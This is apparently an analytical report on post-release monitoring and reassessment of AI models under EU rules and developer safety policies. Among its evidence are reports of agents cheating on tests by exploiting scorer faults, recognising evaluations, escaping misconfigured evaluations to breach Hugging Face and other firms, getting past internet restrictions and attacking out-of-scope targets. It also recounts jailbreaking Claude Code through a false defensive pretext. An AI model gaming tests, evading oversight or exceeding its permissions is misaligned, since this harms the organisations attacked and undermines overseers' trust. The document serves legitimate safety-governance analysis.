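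Suppose 200 engineers at different water companies paste maintenance records into a chatbot and ask which pump will fail next. The first step might reduce one engineer's conversation to "asks for a prediction of equipment failure from repair records", leaving out the town and the names of colleagues. The analyst would see a cluster of about 200 such requests. If the provider had not expected this use, the cluster would be a good reason to test how well the model makes such predictions.

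Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose subjects it knew in advance, and Clio recovered the mix of subjects with about 94 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can describe common uses, but weaker evidence that it can detect uses nobody thought to include in the test.

*Clio* acknowledges two remaining privacy risks. Personal details might get past several privacy protections, especially if those protections fail in the same way. For instance, a language model that does not recognise an unusual identity number as personal might miss it both when writing the description and when checking the summary. A summary might also reveal something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone in it. Anthropic considers this unlikely, and it audits the protections regularly.

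The privacy protections also limit what Clio can find. In the earlier example, a busy product would show a rare behaviour about a hundred times a week. Even if the provider analysed every conversation, these cases would pass a minimum of 50 only if the system put at least half of them in the same cluster, which is doubtful if they occurred in different languages and on different subjects. A lower minimum would reveal more rare behaviour, but also more about individual customers.

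A description of a request also does not show whether the model fulfilled it. The provider learns that engineers ask the model to predict pump failures, but only the engineers find out whether the predictions were right. Customers' corrections or thanks sometimes hint at the result. Usage analysis can suggest what to test, but the provider still has to run the test.

Newer methods address parts of these problems. In 2025 researchers at Google proposed Urania, which produces similar summaries with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result only slightly. Privacy then depends on a provable limit instead of a language model's judgement, but the added randomness can obscure small groups, so Urania doesn't help with rare behaviour. In the same year Anthropic published "hierarchical summarisation", which summarises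 single interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can expose a harmful project whose individual steps look harmless.

### An espionage campaign that monitoring revealed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious activity on its service in September and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. They built their own software around the model, gave it small tasks that seemed legitimate in isolation, and told Claude it was doing defensive security work. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the affected organisations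 and the authorities.

The model's separate skills in programming and security were already known. Monitoring revealed how much of a real campaign a released model could carry out once determined users had given it a harness and a false explanation. In the terms used earlier, this was mostly an added ability. It would give a signatory several grounds for a new assessment, since both the use of the model and its access to tools had changed. The successful break-ins would probably also count as serious cybersecurity breaches, which require an initial report within five days.

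The attackers would never have reported what they had found, so the provider's logs were probably the quickest way to learn of it. In the same logs, Anthropic also found that the model had sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. A test that counted only the model's claims of success would have overestimated the danger.

This case doesn't show how often such monitoring works. Anthropic caught this group after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and nobody knows how many others it missed. Outsiders also depend largely on Anthropic's account, because Anthropic holds the records. If the attackers had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, its developer would have had no such records.

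### What the AI Office told signatories in July 2026

The AI Office discussed usage data with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it also warned them about "marginal risk" clauses. According to the European Commission, the signatories established the Taskforce, which the Office chairs, to promote consistent application of the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary by a digital-policy project, reports that the Office explained how analysing a model's use can support post-market monitoring and contribute to assessments of systemic risk. Such information can complement the tests done before release.

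Digital Magazin says the Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August. It also says the Office linked usage analysis to Measure 3.5 and wants the data to inform several steps of a risk assessment. The magazine concludes that a provider that tests once and considers the matter closed no longer meets the Commission's expectations.

That conclusion has been right since 2025, when the Code first required post-market monitoring. According to both accounts, the Office described what usage analysis can contribute but did not make it compulsory. In practice, the meeting affects what counts as "appropriate". A provider with complete logs and the means to analyse them would now struggle to explain to the Office why it had ignored them, though a provider with no logs could still rely on other methods.

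### Who has to tell the model's provider

The Californian provider's logs would not show that a water company had replaced a working valve, so the provider would have to hear it from the water company or the Tallinn firm. The Act requires some reporting up the supply chain, but only for high-risk systems and only as far as the system's provider, not the model's provider.

| Who learns of a problem | Whom the Act requires them to tell | Which systems |
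|---|---|---|
| A deployer, such as the water company (Article 26) | The provider of the system and, for a risk or serious incident, the authorities | High-risk only |
| The provider of a system, such as the Tallinn firm (Article 73) | The national authorities, for a serious incident | High-risk only |
| The provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The AI Office, for a serious incident | Any system built on the model |

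An assistant for water companies would be high-risk if it served as a safety component in the supply of water, but probably not if it only drafted repair orders for engineers to approve. In that case, these articles would not require the water company or the Tallinn firm to report anything. If it were high-risk, the water company would have to monitor it and inform the Tallinn firm of serious problems. The Tallinn firm would have to collect and analyse information about the assistant's performance under Article 72 and report serious incidents to the authorities. None of these articles requires the Tallinn firm to inform the developer in California, and none covers a surprising ability that has caused no trouble.

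The Act regulates the information that model providers give downstream firms more thoroughly than the information that comes back. Providers have to give these firms documentation about a model's abilities and limits. The legislators seem to have assumed that knowledge about a model starts with its developer, which recital 111 contradicts.

The Digital Omnibus has delayed even these limited duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start in December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in water supply, and in August 2028 for systems in products covered by other EU safety laws.

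Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives a different date, 2 August 2026, for when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply to high-risk systems in products such as toys and lifts. This is probably because the amendment postpones the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but not the later chapter that contains these two articles. If so, the duties to monitor systems and report incidents are formally in force but apply to no systems until the classification rules take effect. A deployer's duty to inform the provider is in the postponed chapter, so it is delayed either way.

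In the meantime, reports to the model's provider depend on contracts and goodwill. Signatories to the Code recognise in one of its recitals that cooperating with downstream firms is important and may involve agreements to share information. A provider could use its standard terms to ask customers to report any new ability they find in cyber offence or the other specified risks. Most customers would not know how to recognise one, but the few that build security tools or laboratory software would, and they are also the most likely to find something important.

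Discoveries can now also reach the provider indirectly, through the AI Office. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the reporting channel the Office has opened for downstream providers, along with its tools for complaints and whistleblowers. If the Tallinn firm told the Office about its harness, the Office could pass the information on to the provider. Measure 2.1 would then require the provider, if it is a signatory, to take the information into account when identifying the model's systemic risks. But the firm could choose not to report, and a firm that earns money from a new ability may not want its supplier or a regulator to examine it.

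### What providers cannot see, or may prefer not to

A provider often has no right to examine its business customers' data freely. A hospital or bank that uses a model through an API has its own duties of confidentiality, and its contract may let the provider use its data only as needed to run the service. The Code therefore provides for privacy-preserving logging and the analysis of metadata, such as the time and volume of requests. It also permits signatories to remove details from incident reports where other EU laws require it. These methods work fairly well for discoveries that show up across many customers, but badly for a discovery made by a single customer, whose activity the protections are meant to hide. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to document how downstream firms integrate a model only as far as the signatories know, which allows for the many cases where they don't.

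Some services delete each request and answer once the model has responded. The provider can still check requests while processing them and count how many triggered a warning, but it can look only for dangers it already knows about. When the provider in the invented case heard of the harness on 1 June, it could have searched stored logs for uses since March. Without logs, it could only start watching from that day. The Code's recital on incident reporting notes that relevant information may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows that it matters. Signatories promise to keep documentation of the information they gather about incidents for at least five years, but they do not promise to keep customers' conversations, and the documentation is of no use if they gathered nothing. A general duty to store conversations would be a poor remedy, since it would create a large collection of private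 data that could be stolen. It might be better to keep short, anonymous descriptions of requests in the areas of greatest risk.

A provider that publishes a model's parameters has no logs from the copies that other people run. The Code offers searches of software repositories, malware and forums, together with public leaderboards and academic research. These methods work for discoveries that people publish, and outsiders can investigate a downloadable model more freely than one behind an API because they can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. The same methods are unlikely to reveal a group like GTG-1002, which has strong reasons to hide what it does. The provider needs a larger safety margin before release because it will learn less afterwards.

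The last obstacle affects even a provider that could see everything. The Code's deadlines and duty to reassess depend on what the provider is aware of, so a provider that monitors less will have fewer duties. Commercial pressure not to reopen an assessment therefore also discourages providers from looking for reasons to reopen it. A provider can miss such reasons without hiding anything, if it understaffs its monitoring team or asks the team to look only for breaches of the terms of use.

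The Code makes monitoring a commitment in its own right, so a provider that does none is in breach, whatever it might have found. Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that staff use and no retaliation against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. Measure 8.2 makes management responsible for overseeing whether the people who handle these risks have enough staff, money and computing power. These commitments let the AI Office ask useful questions, but most of the answers will come from the provider.

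Outside evaluators offer better protection because the provider does not decide what they look for or whether they publish. Once an evaluator sends it a finding, the provider can no longer say it was unaware. But this protection depends on how many evaluators the provider admits, and they see the model in tests, not in use at a customer's waterworks. To cover that gap, the Code would need to base a provider's duty on what it should have known from reasonable monitoring. The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" suggests such a standard, but the deadline for completing an update still runs from when the provider actually becomes aware.

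## What newer models showed about the limits of testing before release, 2025 to 2026

Providers would depend much less on logs, customers and outside evaluators if their own tests found nearly every capability before release. The prompting discoveries of 2022 suggest that tests missed a lot at the time, but developers have since learned much about elicitation. Results from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of what tests still miss. In several cases, testers ran the same model under two sets of conditions and published both scores, so a change in the model can't explain the difference.

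### One model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation tests machine reasoning with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses.

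| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary (compaction). Switching to it raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000. A tester who had only the Standard harness would also have concluded that the reasoning setting matters enormously, though it hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter harness.

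ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Standard harness treats every provider's model alike, which makes comparisons fairer. The higher score is the relevant one for a risk assessment, because customers can use the same features.

OpenAI had encountered this problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders were already using. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, already used both settings. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra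 support its explanation.

In this case the provider knew how to get the most from the model and the outside tester did not, the reverse of what happened in 2022. An independent evaluator can therefore underestimate a model even with free access to it, unless the provider explains how to run it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the easy precaution of supplying a guide to setting up its harness.

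People outside the AI companies also still find new capabilities after release. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built on models from OpenAI and Google. ARC-AGI-2 is an older test in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Land's system presents the puzzle to the models as text, as an image or as a programming problem. It collects up to 29 answers, stopping early if they agree. A judge model is then run three times. Each time, it reads all the reasoning together and picks the two best answers, giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The system submits the two answers with the most points, as the test allows two guesses.

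ARC Prize ran the system on 120 puzzles that Land could not see. The system solved 72.9 per cent of them at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 54.2 per cent. The judges contributed part of the gain. On the public puzzles, they found seven more solutions than a majority vote would have. When models usually get a puzzle wrong, the right answer is likely to be in the minority, so a majority vote discards it. Adding detailed prompt templates and repeatedly revising an answer made the results worse.

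Land had developed the method on older models during the autumn of 2025 and assembled the final version in December, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2. An outsider's harness can therefore be ready almost as soon as the model is. Also, neither company would have discovered what the two companies' models could do together by testing only its own, and it is unclear whose Model Report should cover an ability that needs both.

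Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a still larger effect. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness, against 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents measured the higher score itself, probably on the public games, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's figures.

### Longer attempts

Puzzle scores do not measure whether people could do more harm with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on tasks closer to real dangers. In its basic cyber tests, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Testers usually limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each attempt can use. For years, raising the limit rarely changed the result because models lost track of what they had done.

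That had changed by March 2026, when AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reported results obtained with the security firm Irregular. Models could use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt, and they solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain required more tokens than the last. Even so, the average attempt at the full budget cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

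AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, here 80 per cent. For the best models it was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI kept to the lower budget in its published trend so that it could compare models over time. The lower figure therefore understated what the models could do with the larger budget by a factor of about seven.

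Larger token budgets do not help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
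| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25 per cent. In medicine, however, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because the study used only 12 problems.

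The scoring method also favoured long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit repeated answers and scored it on the best one, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was right. This setup is reasonably realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but not for giving medical advice. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

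Other researchers disagree about how far the gains continue. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which uses four different benchmarks, reports that all four systems it covers improved steadily up to 100 million tokens, though with shrinking returns. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, ten leading models reached a plateau and often failed to identify the correct answer among their own. A fixed budget for all tests would therefore make little sense. A provider can instead publish scores at several budgets, so the AI Office can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

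AISI's work with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it tested before deployment, shows how quickly a failed test can go out of date. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site. AISI warned that this failure does not show that the model is unable to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems.

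Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). AISI reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the company network in six. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be partly luck. The simulated networks also had no defenders, which makes them easier than most real targets. But a Model Report that recorded the earlier failure as a limit on the model's ability would have needed correcting within weeks.

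### What counts as success

Testers who agree on the harness and the budget may still disagree about the score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

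| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was unlikely to be far ahead of its rivals, but it relied more on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared than on these estimates.

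The standard rule counts a successful exploit as a failure. That is sensible for measuring how much work a model can do without cheating, but in an assessment of cyber risk, the cheating is itself evidence that the model can find weaknesses and tends to use them. A provider that reported only the 11.3 hours would leave out the part of the result that matters most for safety. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

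METR had access to a version of OpenAI's model without guardrails and could read its reasoning, which is better access than most evaluators get. But it warns that the usual evaluation before release cannot show whether a model is merely learning to hide misconduct from the developer's monitoring. Checking that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its text. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

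### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models misbehaved less in tests of covert misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested. Some of the apparent improvement from safety training might therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

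Testers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested by reading its reasoning, but this check has become less reliable. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), AISI compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent of cases, so a tester who relied on them would have thought that awareness was declining.

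Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can check whether it distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use these calculations to tell the two apart in all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

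Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is still in dispute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

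A developer can at least measure how artificial its tests look. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get round safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model may know it is being tested without saying so. The comparison also needs real conversations, so a developer can't complete it until people are using the model.

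### A thousand clean results and a billion requests

If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3 per cent. By the formula given earlier for rare behaviours, a model with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through all the trials without a failure. The upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Over a billion similar requests, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3 million failures.

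This is an upper limit, so the true number could be zero. But lowering the limit tenfold through testing alone takes ten times as many clean trials.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure each request's chance of succeeding, which they call its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the request many times or, for a fixed answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Even a test with no failures then shows which requests came closest to failure.

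Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it approximately follows the formula

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest values in the test and then use the formula for much larger values of *n*. In an invented test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 might have at least a 0.01 per cent chance of producing instructions for a poison, and one in 1,000 at least a 0.1 per cent chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Under the formula it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests.

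| One request in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

The provider can combine such forecasts to estimate the chance that at least one request succeeds. If the requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, which can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

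To check the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

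Most of these checks concerned the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, such as an instruction for making chlorine gas, although it could convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, Jones and colleagues forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were correct in 75 per cent of cases. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, choosing such an answer is quite different from taking the action it describes.

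The method was least useful for deciding which of two models would write more effective attacks on a fixed budget. It was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

A provider should not apply the formula to a billion requests with much confidence, because the largest sets in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests resembled those the model would later receive, and did not study what happens when they differ, as when real attackers change their approach after one fails. The method also can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of, because the provider has to name the behaviour before it can measure its probability.

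### Agents that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, disclosed that it had been hacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The same kind of behaviour had disrupted METR's time-horizon measurements a few weeks earlier, but this time the victim was a real company.

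Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

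The developers were training or testing all of these agents at the time, whereas GTG-1002 misused a product already on sale. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A risk assessment that starts at release would have missed the period in which the harm occurred.

The incidents also complicate the usual advice on elicitation, because removing a model's safeguards, giving it tools and letting it work for a long time all make an escape from the test more dangerous. Testers who improve elicitation must also improve containment, or the tests will cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent.

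OpenAI responded with a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked or used unauthorised targets in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI. But in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but their disagreement is a good reason not to accept a single test as proof that a model stays within its instructions.

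### A trial that found less danger than the benchmarks

All the evidence so far suggests that tests understate what models can do, but tests can also overstate the danger. Language models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps people with little training do laboratory work.

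Researchers randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks.

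The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from a quarter of the control group's to 2.6 times as high. People with access to models did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent of the control group, though chance could explain the difference. They also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated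 that success was 1.4 times as high with access to models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A provider that had inferred a large danger from written tests alone would still have had reason, after the trial, to lower its estimate for novices in mid-2025. The trial does not justify the same conclusion about the models of late 2026 or about trained biologists. Reassessment can lower an estimate as well as raise it, and a trial with people measures whether they can get a useful answer from the model and act on it, which a benchmark does not.

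### What better testing could catch

Providers could close the harness gap most easily where they already know the best settings. They can test with the software they sell, tell outside evaluators how to use it, and try the best public harnesses. They can also pay skilled outsiders to build new harnesses before release, since Land needed only a few months and other people's models to do this. Testing before release can't cover harnesses invented later, so providers need a safety margin for those.

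Money is the main limit on repeating short attempts. AISI's basic cyber suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each, at an average of $10, would cost about $3,550 per model, which is little for a large developer. The longest tasks are harder to repeat. AISI estimates that work taking a person a week requires billions of tokens, and testers can't run such an attempt many times before a launch. The price of tokens also tends to fall, so an attack that is too expensive at release may be affordable a year later without any change to the model.

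Testers can deal with cheating by examining successful attempts and publishing the results under each way of counting those that cheated. This requires skilled people more than computing power, and a release schedule may not leave them enough time. It is harder to stop models from recognising tests. More artificial tests of the same kind would only give the model more tests to recognise. Tasks copied from real use should help, but early results on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour are too mixed to show how much.

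No practical number of trials is enough to detect rare behaviour, and forecasting it requires requests like those that customers will send. A provider could obtain such requests through a limited release. It would first offer the model to a few thousand customers, study their requests and apply a method like that of Jones and colleagues before admitting everyone else. This would also reveal some harnesses that the provider had not thought of. However, the first customers may not include the people most likely to misuse the model, and a limited release does not help a provider that has already published the model's parameters.

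## Duties to reassess in US state law and developers' own policies, 2023 to 2026

Developers were promising to reassess their models before any law required it. Anthropic published the first policy on catastrophic risks from its own models in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California, New York and Illinois then based their laws on these documents, which the statutes call frontier AI frameworks. The laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A developer's duties in the United States after a new capability is discovered therefore depend heavily on what it has promised.

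### Compute and the calendar

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months, during which improvements made after training could accumulate. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so a developer that doubles both reaches the fourfold mark.

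The six-month trigger covered new prompts and harnesses, which do not add to a model's training compute. Estimates of compute-equivalent gains, such as those by Davidson and colleagues, are too unreliable to serve as a trigger. Elapsed time is a crude measure, but everyone can agree on when six months have passed.

Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. The October 2024 revision also dropped the requirements to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally what further research would add. Anthropic thought the science of testing was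 too immature to support a precise buffer.

Neither trigger depended on a particular discovery. If an outsider published a powerful harness the week after an assessment, the policy allowed Anthropic to wait almost six months before testing with it. But the next assessment would still be due even if nobody at the company had noticed the harness or thought it important.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now considers that it cannot make that commitment without regard to what its competitors do. The new policy also replaces fixed triggers for testing with Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months.

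Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic sets out the test results, other evidence and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Older models stay in the report for as long as they are publicly available. In this respect the policy goes further than the Code of Practice, whose six-monthly updates cover only a provider's most capable models.

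Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, in which case the analysis is due within 30 days. A discovery about a model already released fits neither case, so it can wait for the next Risk Report.

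Under Anthropic's policy, a newly discovered ability could go unreported for nearly seven months. If Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January that covers its models as of 1 January, and a customer finds a new ability on 2 January, Anthropic may mention the discovery in that report but does not have to. The next report is not due until the end of July. As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic would still have to respond within a "reasonable" time, but that duty comes from European rules, not its own policy.

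Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do in response. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and shares the full text with at least 200 employees.

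Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk are right.

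GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded that on balance it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not honour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For discoveries after release, the new policy is weaker mainly in what it requires after a bad result. The old policy required safeguards to be in place after such a result, while the new one requires the company to explain its reasoning publicly and requires a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

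### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties reassessment to deployments rather than dates. It covers a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. This includes letting customers fine-tune an existing model, publishing its parameters or adding important features, if the change makes earlier reports outdated. It also includes a minor update that proves unexpectedly capable. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

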